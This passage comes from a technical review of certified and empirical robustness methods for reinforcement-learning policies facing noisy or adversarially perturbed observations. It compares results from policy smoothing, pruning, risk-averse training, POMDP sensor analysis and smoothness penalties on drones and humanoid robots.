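The policy with the largest certified radius performed worst in the table, both with and without an attack. Ahmed explains that the copy learned from situations the original policy had reached, then encountered others for which it had no examples. MACER worked well when the robots kept practising, because it then applied to situations they encountered.

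With 500 noisy copies of the input and the confidence level that Ahmed chose, the certified radius also can't exceed about 0.22. The copied policy's radius was close to this maximum, which means noise almost never changed its action. A policy that ignored its input would reach the maximum exactly.

Using the vote with σ = 0.10 also cut clean success to about 65% for every policy that had been near 95%. Ahmed therefore recommends running the policies without the vote, but then the certificate no longer applies. The certified radius was also small compared with the attacks. Each robot's observation has 75 numbers, and shifting all of them by 0.20 gives an error of total size 1.7, about eight times the largest average radius.

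The attack results may overstate robustness. A one-step attack of radius 0.20 cut ordinary PPO's success rate to 2.5%, while a ten-step attack with the same radius and five random starts left it at 72.5%. The ten-step attack should normally reduce success more, so it probably missed some of the worst input errors.

### Risk aversion and the certified bound

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* also tests whether cautious training leads to better certificates. Its agents maximize an exponential utility:

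(1/β) · log(average of exp(β · return)) ≈ average return + (β/2) · variance.

A negative β penalizes unpredictable returns. For an agent that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average return is 0.5, but the utility at β = −1 is 0.38. This penalty applies to variation from chance events, whereas the reduced-sensitivity rule penalizes variation across possible inputs.

The study trained agents with different values of β, added noise to their observations and computed certified lower bounds on their performance. In the lunar-landing game, the bound rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. It also rose and then fell in cartpole and a machine-maintenance task. Moderately risk-averse agents generally had higher bounds than risk-neutral ones, even when the bound was on the ordinary average return. The best β for one task doesn't carry over to others, because the study rescaled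 the rewards in each.

The maintenance task suggests why some caution helps. The agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out faster as it deteriorates, and a cautious agent repairs it earlier. Caution may help because a healthier machine wears slowly, so missing an early repair does little harm. That is more convincing than the study's argument that errors change a cautious agent's decision less often, since any repair threshold has states just above and below it where a small error changes the decision. If this explanation is right, caution reduces the harm from a wrong action, but the agent's decisions may be as sensitive to errors as before. An agent that is too cautious pays for repairs that the machine doesn't need.

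Some of the comparisons are less informative because the attacks are so large. In the lunar-landing game, σ was 0.05 and the attack budget went up to 1, or 20σ. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, a 99% success rate falls to a guaranteed 5% at 4σ. At the largest budgets, a valid bound of this general kind can be little better than the agent's worst possible return.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for their bound, so the assumption may do little harm. But the newer study doesn't prove the same for exponential utility.

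### Pruning and a bound that is too loose to use

From their limit on sensitivity, which pruning can't raise, Pedley and colleagues derive a limit on the value that a policy loses under attack. For the policies in their experiments, it is roughly

19,802 · 4 · L · ε,

if γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1. The factor 4 comes from the randomness of the policy's actions, and L is the limit on sensitivity calculated from the weights. With ε = 0.05, the loss is at most about 4,000 times L. No policy in such a task can lose more than 100, so the limit is useful only if L is below about 0.025. L is a product with one factor per layer, and a hidden layer of 256 neurons typically starts training with a factor above 10. Pruning lowers the limit, but it would have to lower it enormously before it guaranteed anything.

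The paper describes its gains as "certified robustness", but its experiments measure returns under four kinds of attack. The researchers pruned agents for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah that had been trained with the smoothing penalty of Zhang and colleagues. Pruning the smallest weights raised the average return under attack by 23% to 26%, with no loss of clean return. These figures are somewhat flattering because they are for the pruning level that gave the best combined result in each task.

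The gains were not reliable across training runs. Pedley and colleagues also report the worst of five runs for each of four pruning methods in each task. In 9 of these 12 cases, the worst run was no better than the unpruned baseline, and in one it reached only 22% of the baseline. The best pruning level is also unclear. They recommend removing 30% to 50% of the weights in Hopper and Walker2d and 50% to 70% in HalfCheetah, but only 4 of the 12 best levels in their table fall within those ranges.

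### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* calculates how wrong the sensor model can be without causing more loss than the designer can accept. The model gives the probability of each observation in each state. The analysis finds the largest δ for which the policy's value stays above a threshold even if all these probabilities are off by up to δ. Increasing δ never raises the worst-case value, so the algorithm can find the largest δ by bisection.

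In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. Its policy loses 5% of its value if the probabilities are off by 0.0031. If the designer expected the agent to hear correctly 85% of the time, a true rate of 84.7% could cause this loss. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect, and the probabilities can be off by 0.14 before its policy loses 5%. This policy can't lose more than 35% of its value however bad the sensor is.

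The analysis can also help a designer choose between policies. In a quality-control example, one policy relies on an inspection machine that is 99% accurate, and another is designed for a machine that is 90% accurate. Both let through about one bad part in 100, but the second tolerates a much larger drop in accuracy.

This certificate covers the return of a whole policy and doesn't change how the policy acts, so it doesn't reduce clean return. But it requires a complete model of the task and a policy that a small table of memory states can represent, which rules out most neural networks. The analysis took about 2 seconds on a version of RockSample with 801 states and about 31 minutes on one with 16,385. Those times are for an analysis that lets the sensor's error vary with the agent's memory. The analysis is harder when the error must be fixed, and took 3.5 hours instead of 6 minutes on a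 problem with 6,273 states.

### Compared with sensitivity-based choice

Policy smoothing's guarantee applies to the rewards the agent actually earns, so unlike the guarantee from Everett and colleagues, it doesn't require accurate Q-values.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Computing cost | Clean performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case rule | A limit on the Q-value lost at one decision | Error within the radius, accurate Q-values | Under 2 ms per decision for small networks | 36% to 45% lower in four video games, at an unstated radius |
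| Reduced-sensitivity rule | The same kind of limit, never a smaller one | The same | Similar | Not measured |
| Policy smoothing | Average return of an episode | Total error within a budget, realistic test episodes | 10,000 test episodes, then one noise sample per decision | Depends on σ |
| Majority vote | One action stays the same | Error within the certified radius | Hundreds of network runs per certified action | Success down from about 95% to 65% on the robot grid |
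| Sensor-error analysis | Return of the whole policy | Known model, small memory | Seconds to hours, before use | Unchanged |

The 10,000 test episodes take about half an hour for cartpole and nearly four hours for Freeway on a single graphics card. Engineers need a simulator to run them, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that simulator is. CARRL doesn't need test episodes, but it has to compute new bounds at every step.

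The drawbacks in the last column were measured on different tasks and with different error sizes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Everett and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues and the risk-aversion study all used Cartpole, which is the closest thing to a common test, but each measured something different, and neither of the later studies ran CARRL. Kumar and colleagues compared smoothed agents with undefended ones, Ahmed compared several ways of training on the same grid, and Pedley and colleagues compared pruned agents with unpruned ones. None of them tested a penalty on width.

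A designer could combine the two approaches, because policy smoothing works with any policy. The software would add noise to each observation before passing it to an agent that uses the reduced-sensitivity rule. Running 10,000 episodes at each of several values of λ would give a certified return for each λ. For a given σ and budget, raising λ would improve the guarantee only if it made the agent do better on noisy readings, so the experiment would show whether a smaller width is worth the value given up.

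## Evidence from robots and from changes nobody trained for

Simulated motors can often change their force instantly, so a policy trained in simulation may send a real robot abrupt commands that its motors can't follow. To prevent this, many roboticists train policies to respond less to small changes in their inputs. Their main aim is smooth motion, and they limit decision sensitivity rather than the width of an action's value. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on the reduced-sensitivity rule, but they show the drawbacks of lower sensitivity on physical machines.

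### A drone that saves power but follows its pilot less closely

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The pilot sets how fast the drone should turn about each axis, and the network controls the motors. Their method, CAPS, adds two penalties during training:

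λ_T · ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ + λ_S · ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

Here π(s) is the action the network chooses in state s. The first, temporal penalty discourages changes of action from one time step to the next. The second, spatial penalty discourages differences between the action in s and the action in a random nearby state s̄. Like the smoothing penalty of Zhang and colleagues, it reduces decision sensitivity, but it uses a random error instead of the worst one.

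The table shows results from real flights. PID is a classical controller with no neural network, and Neuroflight is an earlier neural controller whose designers tuned its rewards for smoothness. Roughness is high when the motor signals contain strong, fast oscillations.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
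| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS drew 79% less current, but its tracking error was 79% larger. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for real flight. Using only the spatial penalty, which is closest to the methods in this report, nearly tripled the error.

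The penalties may not explain the whole difference, because the CAPS controllers also trained with a simpler reward. The Neuroflight figures also come from its designers' best controller, while the CAPS figures are averages over ten. All ten CAPS controllers were fit to fly, whereas most Neuroflight controllers worked badly on the real drone. That reliability may matter more to an engineer than a few degrees per second.

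A simpler approach is to keep the network unchanged and filter its commands before they reach the motors. Mysore and colleagues tried this on a toy tracking task. Some filters made the system overshoot, and one caused a complete loss of control, because the network had learned how the system responds to unfiltered commands.

CAPS can also smooth too much. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares it with Grad-CAPS, a variant that targets zigzagging actions rather than every change of action. In two tracking tests, CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, while Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 and −14.2.

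### Walking humanoids

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalize the slope of the policy directly. Their penalty is the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

over the states and actions that occur in training. It measures how quickly the probability of the chosen action changes with the input. With one input, an average action μ(s) and a fixed spread σ, it works out as μ′(s)²/σ². For a small radius ε, the PPO penalty of Zhang and colleagues is about ½ε²μ′(s)²/σ², so in this simple case the two differ only by a constant factor.

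Chen and colleagues started from a limit on the largest slope anywhere, but they couldn't compute it, so they used this average instead. The policy can therefore still be steep in rare states, and the method gives no certificate of robustness.

They trained walking policies in simulation with different penalty weights. The task return measures how well the robot follows commands for speed and turning.

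| Penalty weight | Action jitter | Joint speed | Energy | Task return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.19 | 12.92 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| 0.001 | 3.69 | 11.44 | 27.09 | 26.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.21 | 10.65 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 10.44 | 26.24 | 23.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.75 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

The smallest penalty removed 91% of the jitter and lowered the return by 9%. With the largest penalty, the return was 44% lower than with no penalty, and the joints moved at about a fifth of their original speed, which itself reduces jitter.

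Chen and colleagues chose a weight of 0.002. Adding reward terms for smooth motion, the usual alternative, gave slightly more jitter (5.74) and a similar return (26.56).

They then ran policies with this weight on four real humanoids: two Fourier models, the Unitree H1 and the smaller Berkeley Humanoid. The robots walked on smooth, soft and rough ground, and jitter hardly changed with the surface. Videos also show them recovering from pushes. These tests show that the method works on real robots, but they don't show whether it works better than the alternatives, because the researchers ran no policy trained another way on the hardware.

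In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) build the slope limit into the network by rescaling its weights. This method performed about as well as the gradient penalty on a real humanoid and needed less graphics memory.

*LipsNet* uses a slope limit, K(x), that varies with the input and is learned by a second small network. It divides the policy network's output by the network's local slope and multiplies the result by K(x). The policy can then react sharply in some situations and gently in others. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies a similar idea to the four-legged Unitree Go1 and reports smoother walking, better speed tracking and lower joint power.

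*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the successor to LipsNet, separates two causes of jerky control, which are noisy observations and a policy that overreacts to them. One layer of the network filters out noise frequencies, and another limits how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations. Song, Chen and colleagues tested the network in simulation and on a small driving robot, and report smoother control and better resistance to noise than earlier methods.

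### A comparison on one four-legged robot

*Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods in eight simulated tasks and repeated three of the tasks on a real four-legged robot, which had to imitate a recorded gait, follow speed commands and stand on its hind legs.

On the real robot, all the methods performed about equally well, but the gains in smoothness were smaller than in simulation. Every method produced smoother motion than ordinary training when the robot followed speed commands, but several produced less smooth motion in the other two tasks. One reason is that the ordinary policy had already trained with randomly varied friction, body mass and sensor noise, which made it smoother without any penalty.

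L2C2 and a combination of L2C2 with LipsNet performed best on the robot. L2C2 penalizes changes in both the action and the estimated state value between nearby states, so of the methods tested on hardware here, it comes closest to reducing value sensitivity. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two penalties, so we can't tell whether the value penalty helped.

In simulation, the combined method was 26.8% smoother than ordinary training and reduced return by at most 2.8%. These figures exclude two of the eight tasks, where results varied widely between methods. In one of them, the lunar-landing game, the combined method lowered the return from 170 to −281. Christmann and colleagues suspect that the policy settled on smooth control before it had learned to land.

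The same danger is clearer with another method, which limits the slope of the network's last layer. In a task where a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube to match a target, this method cut roughness from 1.82 to 0.09, but the return fell from 5,025 to 166.

### Arms and legs need different limits

A walking robot's legs have to react quickly to uneven ground, while its arms and head should stay steady. A single limit on sensitivity for the whole body can't suit both well. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits physical motion instead. Its method, DeCap, allows the leg joints 30 times as much acceleration as the arm joints. During training, an episode may end early when a joint gets close to its limit, so the policy loses the rewards it would have earned later.

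In simulation, the arm commands changed at 0.65 radians per second with DeCap and 1.76 with the gradient penalty of Chen and colleagues. The leg commands changed at 8.75 radians per second with the gradient penalty and 5.92 with ordinary smoothness rewards. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, DeCap's arm commands changed 2.5 times more slowly than those of policies trained with smoothness rewards.

*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) also criticizes uniform limits and notes that earlier work of this kind mainly aimed to reduce oscillation. But the gradient penalty is still in use. *DAMP* (2026) adds it to PPO to train a humanoid to walk.

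The same objection applies to the reduced-sensitivity rule, which uses one λ for every situation. An action's value may depend heavily on the input because the situation requires a quick reaction, such as braking for a car that has just cut in.

### What stronger attackers did to earlier results

The 2022 tests by Liang and colleagues used much stronger attackers than the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, but allowed errors of the same size, so the defences faced attacks they were meant to withstand. The table compares the lowest returns under attack from the two papers.

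| Task | Policy | 2020 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Ordinary PPO | 734 | 160 |
| Hopper | PPO with smoothing penalty | 1,403 | 856 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary PPO | 914 | 804 |
| Walker2d | PPO with smoothing penalty | 2,468 | 1,042 |

The advantage of the smoothing penalty shrank from 1,554 points to 238 in Walker2d but stayed at roughly 700 in Hopper. The first tests had made the Walker2d policy look much safer than it was. Some of the change may come from differences between the trained networks.

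A stronger attacker can't break a valid certificate, but many real changes fall outside the set of errors that it covers.

### Brightness, blur and small rotations

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested video-game policies on images with simple changes that didn't depend on the policy. These changes included more brightness and contrast, compression artifacts, blur, a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a small change of perspective. A person can still easily recognize the game after any of them.

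Small changes to the image greatly reduced the scores of ordinary policies. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees reduced the score to 2 points, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction reduced it to 13.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with policies trained with RADIAL or SA-DDQN, a version of Zhang and colleagues' DQN method. The table shows each policy's drop in score as a percentage of the difference between its clean score and the lowest possible score.

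| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness and contrast | 97.1 | 88.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 98.4 | 96.0 | 100 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Blur | 98.3 | 0.3 | 98.5 | 100 | 80.5 | 90.1 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
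| Shift | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This table doesn't support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary policies are more robust to such changes. The ordinary policy did better than SA-DDQN in four of the twelve cases, by at most 3.8 points, and worse in five. In BankHeist, blur barely affected SA-DDQN but destroyed the ordinary policy's score. Most of the other losses are too close to 100% for a useful comparison. Korkmaz reused the sizes of the changes from the tests on ordinary policies, where they had already caused severe damage.

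A second test, which varied the size of the changes, gives better evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the defended policies collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. The ordinary policy did fail when brightness rose by 40 and contrast also increased. Korkmaz reports that the ordinary policy also did better under other changes, including rotation and compression, over a wide range of sizes.

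Korkmaz attributes this to the kind of pattern each change affects. Attacks mostly add fine detail, such as differences between neighboring pixels, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole image evenly. A network that learns to resist fine-detail changes may become more vulnerable to changes that affect the whole image. The explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to show how general the effect is.

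### What the defences promised

Defenders can reply that their methods were not designed to withstand these changes. Zhang and colleagues trained their video-game policies to resist errors of one grey level per pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A brightness increase of 3.1 is about three times as large, and a one-pixel shift can change a pixel at the edge of a bright object by 100 grey levels or more. Poor performance under either change therefore doesn't invalidate a certificate for errors of one grey level.

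This is a good defence of the certificates, but it doesn't help a designer decide which policy to use. If a delivery robot is more likely to encounter changes in light than an attacker, and the defended policy handles those changes worse, the ordinary policy may be safer despite having no certificate.

Everett and colleagues' rules avoid part of this problem. They don't retrain the network, so they can't create new weaknesses in it, but they don't remove the old ones either. If the whole image is 20 grey levels too bright and the assumed radius is one, the software computes bounds only over images within that radius of the bright image. The true image isn't among them, so neither the worst-case value nor the width accounts for it.

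### Sensitivity that moves elsewhere

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined which parts of an image a policy is most sensitive to. For each image in a run, the method computes the gradient g of

J = −log(probability of the action chosen for the original image).

J rises as the policy moves away from its original choice, so the gradient g points in the direction that changes the decision fastest. The method then finds the single direction that best matches these gradients over the whole run, which is the main eigenvector of the average of g·gᵀ. This direction has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image.

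The defended policies were still sensitive in some areas of the image, but these areas differed from those of ordinary policies, and the sensitivity was concentrated on fewer pixels. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied much more from moment to moment. A policy can therefore have low sensitivity on most images but very high sensitivity on a few. Korkmaz also mentions a 2021 study that found harmful perturbations for policies trained to resist them.

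These measurements don't show that the defended policies play worse. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and a steep one doesn't necessarily mean that any error within the assumed radius changes the action. Zhang and colleagues' Freeway policy, for example, had a certificate for every action in the games they tested.

Another finding from 2021, cited in Korkmaz's 2023 paper, is more relevant to the reduced-sensitivity rule. Adversarially trained networks learn inaccurate Q-values for actions other than the best one. This does little harm if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. But the reduced-sensitivity rule compares the values of all the actions and often rejects the apparent best, so applying it to such a network could mean relying on the network's least accurate estimates.

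### Whether low sensitivity predicts robustness to other changes

The 2024 paper also measures whether a policy's weak points stay the same when the images change. It takes the direction the policy is most sensitive to in a run with altered images and calculates how strongly the policy responds to that direction on normal images. A score of 1 means the policy responds as strongly as it does to the most sensitive direction for normal images, and 0 means it doesn't respond at all.

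| Images | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, second run | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brighter, more contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Rotated | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blurred | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Two runs with normal images usually give similar directions, though less so in Pong. Blurred or rotated images give quite different directions. An engineer who measures sensitivity only on normal images would therefore miss many of the weak points that appear when the camera is out of focus or slightly tilted.

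The robot experiments give some reason for optimism about situations well outside normal walking. When Christmann and colleagues lifted their robot off the ground or flipped it over, ordinary policies tended to produce sudden bursts of rapid movement that could damage the motors. The policy trained with L2C2 and LipsNet stopped moving until someone put the robot back on its feet. The researchers saw this difference in a demonstration but did not measure it.

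Chen and colleagues moved their policies from one physics simulator to another, and the return fell only slightly for the full-sized humanoids. They didn't test unsmoothed policies this way, so the small drop may have little to do with the penalty.

The drone flights do include such a comparison. The average tracking error of the CAPS controllers was almost the same in simulation (9.26 degrees per second) as in reality (9.28). Mysore and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage. But Neuroflight, the less smooth controller, tracked better in both settings, and its error fell from 7.30 in simulation to 5.19 in reality. Its weaknesses on the real drone were oscillation and high power use.

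Low sensitivity and robustness can also occur together without one causing the other. Training with varied friction, mass and sensor noise prepares a robot for different conditions, and in Christmann and colleagues' tests it also made the robot's movements smoother. A policy trained this way might cope well with a slippery floor, while an equally insensitive policy trained with only a sensitivity penalty might slip. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of varied training, researchers would have to train policies with and without the penalty under the same range of conditions, then test them in conditions absent from training.
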